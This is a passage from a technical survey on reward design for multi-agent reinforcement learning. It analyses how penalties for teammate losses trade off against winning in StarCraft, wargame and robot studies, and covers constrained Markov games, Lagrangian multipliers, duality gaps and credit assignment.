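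### A closer look at *Two-Bridge*

*Two-Bridge* gives enough numbers to calculate the penalty its reward puts on each loss. Five marines start on a map divided by a cliff with two bridges. They can win by reaching a beacon or by killing a scripted group of three, five or eight enemies. The paper compares three learning algorithms. MaskPPO controls all five marines with a single policy, while MAPPO and QMIX treat each marine as a separate agent.

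A StarCraft II marine has 45 health points. At a penalty of 0.05 per point, losing a marine from full health reduces the reward by 2.25. MaskPPO subtracts another 1 for the death, for a total of 3.25. Winning a fight (+10) is worth 20 points more than losing one (−10), so the penalty per marine is about 0.16 of that difference for MaskPPO and 0.11 for the other two. Both values are well inside the range where Measured would be best.

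The reward also counts enemy losses, so a kill can offset the penalty for losing a marine. Killing an enemy marine earns 3.25 points with all three algorithms. Trading one marine for one enemy marine nets zero for MaskPPO but gains the team 1 point for MAPPO and QMIX. With those two, the reward slightly favours attrition even though it also penalises damage.

A team can score higher by hiding until time runs out than by fighting and losing. The penalty is 15 for running out of time and only 10 for losing a fight, but a team that loses a fight also loses points for each marine killed. Suppose five marines fight five enemies, and ignore the reward for moving towards an objective. If MaskPPO's team loses all five marines and kills three enemies, it scores −10 − 16.25 + 9.75 = −16.5, which is worse than the −15 for running out of time. It has to kill four enemies for a lost fight to score better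 than running out of time. For MAPPO and QMIX, killing two is enough.

Discounting makes the penalty for running out of time even weaker. All three algorithms use a discount factor of 0.99, and a game can last 600 steps. At the first step, a penalty of 15 at step 600 is worth only 15 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.04, while a penalty of 10 for losing a fight at step 100 is worth about 3.7. Running out of time has the largest penalty before discounting, but the smallest after discounting to the start of the game, when the team chooses where to go.

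In the experiments, most failures were timeouts, and teams rarely won by fighting, even when they outnumbered the enemy five to three. The results don't show that the penalty for losses taught the teams to be passive. Timeouts dominated for all three algorithms on the layouts where the beacon wasn't close, and MaskPPO, which has an extra penalty for deaths, didn't stand out. MaskPPO also differs from the others in more than its reward, so this is weak evidence either way. The paper suggests that the teams failed to commit to one of the two objectives. The reward for movement could contribute to this, since agents earn it for getting closer to either the beacon or the enemy, and a step towards one may be a step away from the other.

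An early pilot study for the same benchmark shows that penalizing deaths doesn't necessarily produce careful behaviour either. Its reward subtracted 1 for each friendly marine lost and added 1 for each enemy killed. The trained policies mostly moved one marine at a time and switched to another only after the first had died. One policy lost its leading marine and then often left the others idle until time ran out. That policy was both reckless and passive, probably because it had not learned to coordinate the group.

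It is harder to work out how the other air-combat and wargame rewards weigh losses against winning. *DRG-MAPPO* gives symbols for its win, defeat, kill and death terms but no values, so readers can't calculate how many points of win rate an aircraft was worth. Its reward also penalizes danger before any harm occurs. When a missile is approaching, the aircraft receives a penalty at every step, which grows as the missile gets closer. This gives the learner much more frequent feedback than deaths do, but an aircraft that evades five missiles may be penalized more than one that the first missile destroys, unless the death penalty makes up the difference.

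*DRG-MAPPO*'s training curves also show how a designer who watches only the total reward can see rapid progress without knowing which part of the goal is improving. The average reward rose from about −450 to zero by around episode 400, while the win rates of all the methods were still in a slow initial phase that lasted until about episode 800. The early gains probably came from improvements such as staying inside the boundary, since leaving it was a major source of penalties at the start.

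### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

Sawtell and colleagues use a different form. Two players each command ten squads on a map made of connected patches of terrain, and each tries to hold certain target locations when the game ends. One neural network controls all of a player's squads, and both players learn at the same time. When opposing squads meet, a version of Lanchester's equations determines the losses. The final reward is

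R = L × G / (1 + γD)

where G measures how many of the target locations the player holds, weighted by priority, and D is the distance its forces would still have to move to match the ideal distribution over the targets. The constant γ here sets how much D matters; it is not the discount factor. L is the attrition factor, which falls below 1 when the player has lost too many units. The researchers intended L to let a player learn to fall back to a nearby position when taking the target would cost too much.

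Multiplication removes the incentive to flee that the subtracted penalty created. If a win scores L instead of 1, a five-agent team that runs away never wins and scores exactly 0. An untrained team that fights and wins 2% of its games averages slightly more than 0, however many agents it loses, as long as L stays above 0. From the start of training, fighting therefore scores better than running away.

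A factor can also make Screen the best policy. Suppose L is 1 when the team loses at most two agents and 0.5 when it loses more, and suppose Rush always loses three, Screen always loses two, and Measured loses one or two. Rush then scores 0.40, Screen 0.72 and Measured 0.70. Because L drops suddenly at the third loss, it can favour a policy that stays just within the acceptable number of losses, which a constant penalty per death can't do.

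The drawback is that deaths carry no penalty in a game that the team doesn't win. The version of Measured that wins 70% of its games without losing anyone and loses all five agents in the other 30% still scores 0.70, the same as if it had lost nobody in the games it failed to win. A team that is clearly going to lose has no reason to save its remaining members and might as well sacrifice them in a hopeless last attack. This problem is slightly smaller in the wargame, because a player that holds some of its targets still has a reward to protect.

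In the experiments, the two sides often avoided fighting. In one scenario, both sides had the same central target, and Blue had only a tenth of Red's forces. Red learned to swap places with Blue, moving between the target and the patch next door, rather than crushing Blue, and Red usually held the target when the game ended. In another scenario, the sides had equal forces and several targets each, and Sawtell and colleagues describe the result as an "uneasy truce" in which combat was fairly rare. But when the sides had equal forces and only one target, they had to fight for it.

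This wargame study comes closer than most work to testing how agents trade off winning against losses when the opponent is also learning. But it can't show how much the attrition factor matters, because the researchers don't compare these results with training where L is always 1. Players also get no reward for killing enemies, so even without the factor, a player gains little from a fight that doesn't win it territory. And each side's restraint depended on the other's, so it's unclear what would happen against a more aggressive opponent.

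### Separate critics for separate rewards

Even when a designer has settled on a weight, a single combined number can be hard to learn from. Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, studied four robot bodyguards protecting a VIP who walks through a crowd of ten bystanders. The team's reward measures the threat to the VIP, from 0 when there is none down to −1. Each bodyguard also gets a reward of its own, which is 0 while it keeps a suitable distance from the VIP and −1 when it is too close or too far away. The usual approach combines the two:

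r = α × r_team + (1 − α) × r_own

Sheikh and Bölöni object that training on this sum tends to swing between the two aims, especially when one reward comes rarely and the other often. Finding a good α also takes many training runs. Their alternative, DE-MADDPG, keeps the rewards separate by training two kinds of critic, which are networks that estimate future return. A shared critic estimates the team reward from everyone's observations and actions. Each bodyguard also has a critic that estimates that bodyguard's own reward from its own observations and actions. To update a bodyguard's policy, the algorithm works out which change would raise each estimate and adds the two changes.

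In the shopping-mall scenario, DE-MADDPG raised the average total team reward to −6.27, from −7.59 for MADDPG, an established method trained on a combined reward. It also raised the distance reward from −1.44 to −0.30. Adding two general improvements to the training procedure raised the team reward further, to −4.87, but lowered the distance reward slightly, to −0.41. The random-landmark and street scenarios showed the same pattern. In the simplest scenario, with one unruly bystander, DE-MADDPG without the additions was slightly better than MADDPG at protection (−0.07 versus −0.12) but worse at keeping the right distance (−0.31 versus −0.20).

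The most informative result is that both aims improved at once. No method can improve a policy on the Pareto front in one aim without worsening it in the other, so the policy trained on the combined reward must have been well short of the front. In this case, a large part of the problem was therefore poor learning rather than a real conflict between the aims.

Sheikh and Bölöni count the removal of α as an advantage, but adding the two changes with equal weight is still a choice about how much each reward counts. Doubling every number in the distance reward would double its critic's estimates and their effect on the policy, so the scale of the rewards now sets the weight implicitly. Suppose a designer used this method for the five-agent team, with one critic for wins (1 point each) and another for deaths (−1 each). Apart from any differences in how well the critics learn, the team would be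 training at w = 1, where the best policy is Hold back. The designer still has to decide how much a death should count against a win. The bodyguard tests also don't show how well separate critics work against an opposing team, because the bystanders followed fixed rules and did not learn.

### Leaving the choice to a person

Many designers can't say in advance whether saving a teammate is worth 5 percentage points of win rate or 20. Multi-objective reinforcement learning produces a list of trained policies, with the win rate and teammate losses of each, and designers may find it easier to choose from that list.

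The simplest way is to train a separate team for each of several weights w. Perfect training would produce Rush at 0.02, Measured at both 0.1 and 0.3, and Hold back at 0.6. The four training runs would yield only three different policies, and the designer would learn that the policy does not change between 0.1 and 0.3. The list would also have to include casualties, which the published combat results above leave out.

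Training a single network to cover all the weights can take less compute than training one for each. The designer supplies w as an extra input and varies it from game to game during training, so the policy learns to behave differently depending on its value. Someone could then change the weight before a game without retraining. Sheikh and Bölöni tried something similar, but varied the scenario instead of the weight. They trained one set of policies on all four bodyguard scenarios in parallel, using critics designed to work across different tasks. In the shopping mall, the best version's team reward was −3.85, compared with −4.87 for policies trained on that scenario alone, though on the street it was slightly worse (−2.54 against −2.13). Sharing a network therefore doesn't have to reduce performance much, but a change of weight may be harder to handle than a change of scenario, since a small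 change that crosses a threshold can require completely different tactics.

Separate critics for the chance of winning and for future deaths don't provide this flexibility on their own, because each critic's estimates hold only for the policy it was trained with. A critic trained on Rush predicts how many agents will die if the team keeps rushing, and those predictions are wrong for a team that has just switched to a more cautious plan. For the team to apply any weight when it chooses an action, the critics also need training across the whole range of weights.

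Neither approach will put Screen on the list as long as the weights enter through a simple sum, because Screen is inside the convex hull. A different scoring rule can find it. The Chebyshev rule starts from the best value on each aim, here an 80% win rate and 0.2 teammates lost, and measures how far a policy falls short on each. It multiplies the shortfall in teammates by a price, and the policy's score is the larger of the two shortfalls, so lower is better. With a price of 0.04:

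| Policy | Shortfall in wins | 0.04 × extra teammates lost | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Screen | 0.08 | 0.072 | 0.08 |
| Measured | 0.10 | 0.052 | 0.10 |
| Hold back | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Screen has the lowest score because it isn't very far behind on either aim. This rule makes training harder because the score depends on averages over many games and can't be written as a sum of rewards within a single game. The designer must either apply the rule to policies that are already trained or use an algorithm built for scores of this kind.

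## A limit on losses instead of a price

A designer who can't say how much win rate a teammate is worth may still be able to say how many lost teammates are acceptable. In the five-agent example, the designer could ask for the highest win rate among policies that lose at most 2.0 teammates per game on average. This rules out Rush, which loses 3.0. Of the other three policies, Screen wins most often, at 72%. But the mixture of one-third Rush and two-thirds Measured also meets the limit, and it wins 73.3% of games.

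### Constrained Markov games

The formal version of this request is the constrained Markov game, which Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, use as their model of safe team learning. It adds one or more safety costs, each with a limit, to a team game with a shared reward. The agents look for the joint policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

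while keeping every expected cost within its limit:

J_k(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ C_k(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d_k

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and the joint action at step t, R is the reward, C_k is the k-th cost, and d_k is its limit. A policy that meets all the limits is called feasible. The example has one cost, the number of teammates lost, with d = 2.0 and no discounting.

Discounting can make a limit much looser than it looks. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a team that loses all five members at step 100 has expected discounted losses of only 1.83, which is within a limit of 2.0.

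The usual way to train under a limit is to turn it back into a price. The Lagrangian combines the return and the cost in one formula:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d )

The Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the penalty on each unit of cost above the limit d. For any fixed λ, the best policy is the same as with a loss weight w = λ, because the extra term λd is the same for every policy. With a limit, however, the designer chooses d and training finds λ.

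This formula captures the limit if, for each policy, we pick the λ that makes L as low as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, we can make L as low as we like by raising λ. If the policy meets the limit, L is lowest when λ is zero, where it equals the return. With λ chosen this way, the policy with the highest L is the one with the highest return among those that meet the limit.

### How the multiplier settles

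Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. It first holds λ fixed and trains the team on the reward minus λ for each loss. Then it plays some games, measures the average losses, and updates the multiplier with a step size β:

λ ← max( 0, λ + β(losses − d) )

So λ rises while the team is over the limit and falls while the team is under it. The table shows this rule for the four invented policies with β = 0.01, starting from λ = 0 and assuming the team finds the best policy in every round. Rounds 2 to 6 are like round 1, with λ rising by 0.01 each time.

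| Round | λ | Best policy | Teammates lost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Rush | 3.0 | +0.010 |
| 7 | 0.060 | Rush | 3.0 | +0.010 |
| 8 | 0.070 | Measured | 1.5 | −0.005 |
| 9 | 0.065 | Rush | 3.0 | +0.010 |
| 10 | 0.075 | Measured | 1.5 | −0.005 |
| 11 | 0.070 | Measured | 1.5 | −0.005 |
| 12 | 0.065 | Rush | 3.0 | +0.010 |

From round 9 on, the same three rounds repeat: Rush once, then Measured twice. Smaller steps would keep λ closer to 0.067, the price at which Rush and Measured tie. The one-in-three share of Rush isn't a coincidence, because λ can stop drifting only if losses average exactly 2.0. (All this assumes a fixed opponent, since a stronger one would change the losses of every policy.)

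The multiplier settles, but the policy keeps switching between Rush and Measured. Stopping training after round 12 gives Rush, which breaks the limit, while stopping after round 11 gives Measured, which loses half a teammate fewer than the limit allows. To get the mixture, the team has to save both policies and pick one at random before every game. If it picks only once, there is a one-in-three chance that it will rush in every game.

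Once training has settled, either the cost is exactly at its limit or the multiplier λ is zero. If the limit were 4.0, for example, the team would never exceed it, so λ would stay at zero and the team would play Rush. A positive λ with a cost well below the limit is therefore a sign that training hasn't finished.

### One coin or five

The mixture works only if all five agents share one random draw. If each agent instead picks Rush independently with probability 1/3, all five choose Rush in (1/3)⁵ = 0.4% of games and all five choose Measured in (2/3)⁵ = 13.2%. In the other 86.4% of games, the agents choose differently and the team plays neither policy.

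This creates a problem for Lagrangian training, which searches for the λ at which the best available score, max L, is lowest. In the example, that λ is 0.067, where Rush and Measured both score 73.3%. The duality gap is the difference between this 73.3% and the best return a feasible policy can reach. If the team can mix its policies using a shared coin, it reaches 73.3% and the gap is zero. If it must use only one of the four, its best feasible choice is Screen, at 72%, and the gap is 1.3 percentage points.

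There is no such gap with a single agent. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves this for a general class of policies, and *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from it that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. The result depends on being able to randomise between two ways of behaving, which a single agent can always do because it has nobody to coordinate with.

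Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that teams differ from single agents. (The conference lists the paper as *On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.) They assume that every agent sees the full state and chooses its action independently of the others, so the team's policy is the product of the individual policies. Their main tool is the occupation measure ν(s, a), the discounted share of time the team spends in state s taking joint action a.

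Their Theorem 1 restates the team's problem in terms of ν. A function ν is the occupation measure of the best product policy if and only if it maximises

(1/(1 − γ)) Σ r₀(s, a) ν(s, a)

under three groups of constraints, where r₀ is the reward, r_k is the k-th safety score and ξ_k is the lowest acceptable total for that score:

- Occupation: ν is never negative, it sums to 1, and for every state s′, Σ_a ν(s′, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s′) + γ Σ ν(s, a)P(s′ | s, a), where ρ gives the probabilities of the starting states.
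- Safety: (1/(1 − γ)) Σ r_k(s, a) ν(s, a) ≥ ξ_k for every k.
- Product policy: ν(s, a) × ν(s) = ν(s, a₋ₘ) × ν(s, aₘ) for every state, joint action and agent m.

In the last line, aₘ is agent m's action, a₋ₘ is everyone else's, and each term that omits some actions is ν summed over those actions. The shared coin fails this condition. If we treat the choice of plan as a single action in a single state, then ν(s) = 1. When *a* is the joint action in which all five rush, the left side is 1/3. The right side is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, because the other four rush with probability 1/3 and so does agent m.

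The first two groups are linear, and standard methods efficiently solve problems with only linear conditions. The product condition multiplies unknowns together, which makes the problem non-convex. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for such problems. They cite an argument that these problems are probably NP-complete, but don't prove it themselves. The difficulty arises only when a team has limits. A single agent with limits doesn't need the product condition, and a team without limits always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness.

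This leads to the paper's Fact 1: "Constrained cooperative MARL problems can have a strictly positive duality gap." The proof is an example with two agents who repeatedly choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 whenever they match. With γ = 1/2, matching at every step is worth 2. The limits require a discounted total of at least 1/8 from matching on 0 and at least 1/8 from matching on 1. With a shared coin, the agents could match every time and get 2. If they choose independently, their best option is for both to pick 0 with probability 1/4 (or both with 3/4). They then match with probability 1/16 + 9/16 = 5/8, which is worth 1.25 and leaves a gap of 0.75.

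Lagrangian training does badly here. For any Lagrange multipliers, the best response is for both agents always to pick 0 or always to pick 1, and either choice breaks one of the limits. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy is infeasible in every round. More generally, they show that the return approaches or exceeds the best feasible return as training goes on, but the bound on how far the policies break the limits includes a term of twice the duality gap, which does not shrink with training.

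They also propose an algorithm without multipliers. In every round, it checks whether the team is breaking any limits. If so, it tries to correct one of the violations; otherwise, it tries to improve the return. From suitable starting points, it gets close to the best independent policy in the matching game. But in a variant with one strict limit, it can fail in every round while Lagrangian training succeeds in one, so neither method is always better.

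Khan and Subramanian (2023) claim the opposite in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, with a theorem that the duality gap is zero for teams whose agents randomise independently. Their agents can use the whole history of the game, while Chen and colleagues' agents see only the current state. This matters in the matching game, where agents that can use the history could agree in advance to pick 1 at the fourth step and 0 at all the others. They would match every time, and since the fourth step is worth (1/2)³ = 1/8, they would meet both limits without any coin.

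History doesn't always help, though. Suppose only the first choice counts, when the agents have no history to use, and they must match on 0 and on 1 with probability at least 1/16 each. Independent agents then match at most 5/8 of the time, but the Lagrangian method still aims for a match every time. This one-step game seems to meet Khan and Subramanian's conditions (finitely many actions, countable observations and bounded costs), so their claim appears too general.

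In practice, a team can often close the gap by giving every agent the same list of random numbers before the game, so the agents don't have to communicate during play. A random feature of the starting position that every agent can see, such as which side the enemy appears on, could serve the same purpose.

Without a shared signal, designers can settle for the weaker goal of a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024) reach one in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* by solving a constrained problem for one agent at a time and updating the joint policy in the direction of the largest improvement. A better plan may exist that requires two agents to change together.

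A shared coin doesn't remove every source of a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of a gap with a single agent that doesn't know exactly how its environment works and must plan for the worst case.

### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

Gu and colleagues propose two algorithms for constrained Markov games. In both, the agents update their policies one at a time in random order, and each accounts for the changes earlier agents have just made. In MACPO, each agent looks for the small change to its policy that most improves the team's return while keeping its own predicted costs under their limits. If an update goes over a limit, the agent can take a step that only lowers the cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian instead subtracts each cost, multiplied by its own λ, from the objective. It needs less computation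 but enforces the limits less strictly.

The researchers tested both algorithms on simulated robots whose joints belong to different agents, so a "team" might be the legs of one four-legged robot. The robots had to run or handle objects without touching unsafe areas, and there was no opponent. Both algorithms started from unsafe policies and quickly brought costs to zero on the running tasks and almost to zero on a task with two robot arms. Three methods trained without safety limits largely violated those limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and on the four-legged robots it also earned more than ordinary MAPPO, which ignores costs. But neither algorithm beat HAPPO, the strongest of the three methods without limits, on any task, so staying safe did reduce reward.

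Gu and colleagues also prove that the return never falls and the costs stay within their limits at every iteration. The proof covers an idealised version of the algorithm that checks every state exactly. MACPO uses averages and approximations instead, so it can produce a policy that exceeds the cost limits. The guarantee also assumes a safe starting policy, which the experiments didn't have.

The paper's definition of costs is a more serious problem for team combat. Agent i's cost at each step depends on the state and its own action, but not on what its teammates do at that step. Gu and colleagues argue that this is realistic because an action's immediate effects are only local, though it may harm other agents later through the next state. This definition fits a teammate's death poorly, since the death often results from another agent's action, such as leaving a position.

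A designer could charge the cost one step late, in the state where the teammate has just died. The definition then allows it, but the guarantee no longer works. It depends on this bound:

new cost of i ≤ old cost of i + L + ν × (total change in all agents' policies)

L estimates the effect of agent i's own new policy on its cost, and ν is proportional to the most that any single action of agent i can change that cost. Suppose agent 1 is covering agent 2, who is pinned down and will be shot if the cover stops, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2's actions then make no difference to its cost, so L and ν are both zero. The bound therefore implies that agent 2's expected cost can't rise, but that cost does rise if agent 1 walks away.

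The bound therefore fails when one agent's safety depends entirely on another's actions. The team's reward is also agent 1's only reason to stay, because agent 2's death isn't one of agent 1's costs. A cost for the whole team avoids this. Chen and colleagues, like Yang, Jin and colleagues in *DeCOM*, average each safety score over the team and let it depend on everyone's actions. The team then has one limit, but someone still has to work out which agent should change its behaviour to meet it.

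### What exactly to limit

All these limits apply to average losses, which don't show how losses are spread over games. Suppose again that Screen always loses two teammates and Rush always loses three. The table compares Screen with the mixture for two versions of Measured. The steady version loses one or two teammates with equal probability, and the all-or-nothing version loses everyone in 30% of games and nobody in the rest.

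| What the designer limits | Screen | Mixture, steady Measured | Mixture, all-or-nothing Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average losses | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average losses in the worst 20% of games | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Chance of losing three or more | 0% | 33% | 53% |
| Most losses in any game | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The second row is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average number of losses in a chosen share of the worst games, here the worst fifth. (RMIX, a risk-sensitive relative of QMIX, applies CVaR to agents' estimated returns rather than to a separate safety cost.) With a cap of 2.5, the mixture fails in both versions. If Measured is steady, the team can meet the cap by playing Rush in one game out of ten and Measured in the rest, because the worst fifth of games then contains equal numbers of three-loss and two-loss games. That wins 71%, which is less than Screen alone. Replacing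 Measured with Screen in those nine games also meets the cap and wins 72.8%. So a limit on the worst games can make Screen useful, which no fixed price per death could do.

CVaR is harder to train for than an average, because it depends on which games are the worst and isn't a simple sum of losses within each game. Training with a limit on the chance of a bad game is easier. The designer can count 1 when the third teammate dies and 0 for any other death, and the average of this count is the probability of losing three or more. Lagrangian training then works as before. Chen and colleagues mention one such method for teams, which Sheng and colleagues developed in 2023 to allocate cloud computing resources.

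With a 10% limit on the chance of losing three or more teammates, the best mixture in the steady case is again Rush in one game out of ten and Screen in the others. The weakness of a chance limit is that losing three teammates counts the same as losing five, so a team that has already lost three has no further reason to protect the other two.

The strictest limit forbids any violation. If no game may end with more than two losses, the limit rules out every mixture that includes Rush, as well as the all-or-nothing version of Measured. The best remaining choice is Screen, with 72%. If the designer forbids any loss, even Hold back fails, because it loses 0.2 teammates on average. Since an enemy can inflict some losses whatever the team does, a zero-violation limit makes sense only for harms the team can always avoid, such as driving into a wall.

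### No violations at all

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, require every agent to stay out of its unsafe set at every step. They explain why Lagrangian training handles this requirement badly. The update raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. If the limit is zero and the cost can't be negative, λ can never fall. As λ grows, each violation changes the policy more, and training becomes unstable.

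Their method, Def-MARL, replaces the multiplier with a target. Let J here be the cost of doing the task, so that lower is better, and let h measure the worst safety violation, with h ≤ 0 meaning that there was none. For a given target z, training looks for the policy that minimises

max( h, J − z )

Suppose a policy has h = 0.2 and J = 5. With an easy target of z = 10, the two terms, h and J − z, are 0.2 and −5, so training focuses on the violation. With a hard target of z = 3, they are 0.2 and 2, so training focuses on the task. During training, the policy receives many different values of z as input. After training, each agent picks the most ambitious target that it predicts to be safe. In theory, all the agents should then adopt the least ambitious of these targets, but in tests they did about equally well without sharing them.

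Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with fixed penalties and with MAPPO-Lagrangian on simulated navigation tasks and on simulated running robots that had to avoid a moving wall. The official version of MAPPO-Lagrangian changes the multiplier λ at a rate of only 0.0000001, so λ acts like a fixed penalty and its starting value largely determines the outcome. Teams often violated the limits when λ started at 1. Starting it at 5 made them safer but worse at the task, and in a task with a narrow corridor they ignored their goals altogether. With a much faster rate, λ did adapt, but training was unstable. Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious of these teams and did the task much better.

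Even so, it didn't eliminate violations. In six navigation tasks with three agents each, between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents stayed safe for a whole episode. If 98% of agents stay safe, up to 6% of three-agent episodes may contain a violation. In another test, the researchers trained a policy with eight agents and ran it with 512. The safety rate was 99.5%, which means that two or three agents per episode did something forbidden.

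The remaining violations come partly from errors in the network's predictions, and adding a safety margin can make violations less frequent. In one task, 93.4% of agents stayed safe with no margin and 100% with the largest margin. But performance got worse: the task score, where lower is better, rose by about a quarter, from 0.102 to 0.127. So a designer who forbids all violations still chooses how much performance to give up for safety, by setting the size of the margin.

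The researchers also flew small drones through a real corridor to a set of goals. Three drones under Def-MARL succeeded in all 16 runs. A planner that controlled each drone separately succeeded in 62.5% of runs. One that planned for all the drones together never succeeded, because it tended to send one drone to the goals and leave the others behind. Def-MARL's 16 successes are encouraging but statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%. As in the simulations, the drones cooperated with each other and no opposing team tried to stop them.

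The zero-violation requirement also applies only to the finished policy. Def-MARL learns what is unsafe from simulated episodes in which agents break the rules, so it doesn't guarantee safe training.

### Violations during training

*Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) allows more violations early in training so that agents can explore. Each agent learns to predict whether it is about to incur a safety cost. When the predicted risk is high, the agent posts a short message to a shared blackboard, summarizing its state and giving its intention and whether it will give way. Other agents read the most relevant messages before they act. Training also uses a Lagrange multiplier, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode.

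The researchers compared Co2PO with MAPPO-Lagrangian and three other methods. Four of the seven tasks involved simulated robots with a cost on unsafe speed, again with several agents controlling one body and no opponent. On these tasks, the two methods with multipliers behaved very differently:

| Four speed tasks | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Co2PO |
|---|---|---|
| Best return within the limit, average | 1,593 | 1,709 |
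| Final cost, average (limit 25) | 1.5 | 12.3 |
| Highest cost during training, by task | 3 to 4 | 126 to 154 |
| Test episodes over the limit, by task | 0% | 29% to 45% |
| Steps until reported as feasible, by task | 16,000 | 1.6 to 2.8 million |

Co2PO earned about 7% more return and finished within the limit on average, but its cost peaked at five to six times the limit during training. A summary table in the paper gives an average peak of 231, which doesn't match the figures for the individual tasks. In a simulator, these violations waste only computing time, but on real robots they could break a lot of equipment. Patel and Truong acknowledge that peaks like this may be unacceptable in some systems.

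MAPPO-Lagrangian used only 1.5 of its allowance of 25. At the solution, a multiplier should be zero if the limit isn't binding, so either safe behaviour was also the most rewarding or λ was still too high when training ended. The first is unlikely because the methods without limits had much higher returns. The settings also suggest that λ was too high, since MAPPO-Lagrangian started it at 0.78 and changed it with a step size of 0.00001. Co2PO started at 0.1 and used a step size 50 times as large, and its policy network had a learning rate more than five times as high. Some of Co2PO's advantage could therefore come from these settings rather than from the blackboard.

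Removing the blackboard and changing nothing else lowered Co2PO's return from 2,054 to 1,907 on one speed task and from 1,468 to 1,365 on another, which is some evidence that communication mattered. MAPPO-Lagrangian scored 1,904 and 1,374 on the same tasks, about the same as Co2PO without the blackboard.

In the other three tasks, robots moved to goals in a shared space, and the results are less favourable to Co2PO's safety claims. In the easiest task, no method incurred any cost, so Co2PO's higher return than MAPPO-Lagrangian's (10 versus 7.1) had nothing to do with meeting a limit. HAPPO, which ignores costs, had a higher return than both (13). In the two harder tasks, every method exceeded the limit in every test episode. In the first of these, HAPPO ended with a lower cost (47) than MAPPO-Lagrangian (56) or Co2PO (79).

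## Who is charged when a teammate is lost

When a team exceeds a limit on its losses, the training algorithm still has to determine which agent should behave differently. A death usually has several causes. The victim may have walked into the open, a teammate may have stopped covering it, or the enemy may have aimed well. Credit assignment means working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a shared result, whether harm or success. A team can learn quite different behavior from the same death depending on which agent is penalized for it.

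### Three ways to charge for one death

Suppose a scout can cross open ground or stay behind a wall, while a guard can cover the scout or attack. The numbers are invented:

| Scout | Guard | Games won | Scout dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses | Covers | 60% | 10% |
| Crosses | Attacks | 65% | 50% |
| Stays | Covers | 45% | 0% |
| Stays | Attacks | 50% | 0% |

Both agents receive 1 for a win, and the designer's loss weight is 0.2. The designer's best plan is for the scout to cross while the guard covers, which scores 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58.

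If only the lost agent is charged, the guard's reward depends only on winning. It attacks, because attacking raises the win rate by 5 points whatever the scout does. The scout still crosses, and dies in half the games, because its expected reward from crossing is 0.65 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55, compared with 0.50 from staying. If the designer doubles the charge to 0.4, crossing is worth only 0.45 to the scout, so it stays behind the wall. The guard still has no incentive to protect the scout, because the higher charge doesn't affect the guard's reward.

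The designer could instead charge the agent that caused the loss, here the guard whenever the scout dies uncovered. Attacking is then worth 0.55 to the guard and covering 0.60, so it covers. But the scout has no reason to look after itself. Suppose a longer route would cut its risk of dying from 10% to 2% but lower the win rate by 1 point. The designer would prefer the longer route because the lower risk is worth 1.6 points, but a scout that is never charged for its own death would not take it.

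If both agents receive the full penalty for every death, each agent's reward equals the designer's score. The guard then provides cover, and the scout takes the longer route. Hazra and colleagues computed their barrier loss for the whole team for a similar reason.

A shared penalty is a noisy signal. Suppose each of five agents dies in 30% of games, independently of the others, and one of them finds a habit that lowers its own risk to 20%. If it is penalized for all five agents' deaths, its total penalty also varies with its teammates' luck, so it needs about five times as many games to detect the improvement as it would if it were penalized only for its own death. In a team of a hundred, it would need about a hundred times as many.

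A counterfactual charge reduces this noise. It compares the expected deaths after an agent's actual action with the average over the actions the agent might have taken, holding everyone else's actions fixed. Suppose both agents are still choosing at random, and in one game the scout crosses while the guard attacks, which gives 0.5 expected deaths. The average over the guard's two actions is 0.3, so the guard's charge is 0.2. The average over the scout's actions is 0.25, so the scout's charge is 0.25. If the enemy were so accurate that cover made no difference, the guard's charge would be zero. The charges don't have to add up to the expected deaths (here they total 0.45, not 0.5), and the algorithm still has to learn how dangerous each combination of actions is.

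### Personal and shared rewards in two older studies

Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019), in *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games*, compared personal and shared rewards in a simplified hockey-style game with two players a side. One player learned, while a hand-written script controlled its teammate and both opponents. The loss here was of the ball rather than a teammate, but the designers still had to decide who should be penalized for it. The learner received 1 when its team scored and −1 when the opponents did. It could also receive 0.8 for gaining the ball and −0.8 for losing it.

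When these possession rewards followed the whole team, the learner found no useful policy and its team lost overall. Two other versions worked better:

| Possession reward | Goals by learner | Goals by teammate | Goals by opponents | Team's share of possession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the learner's own gains and losses | 54% | 20% | 26% | 48% |
| The same, plus −0.8 when the teammate loses the ball | 20% | 46% | 34% | 58% |

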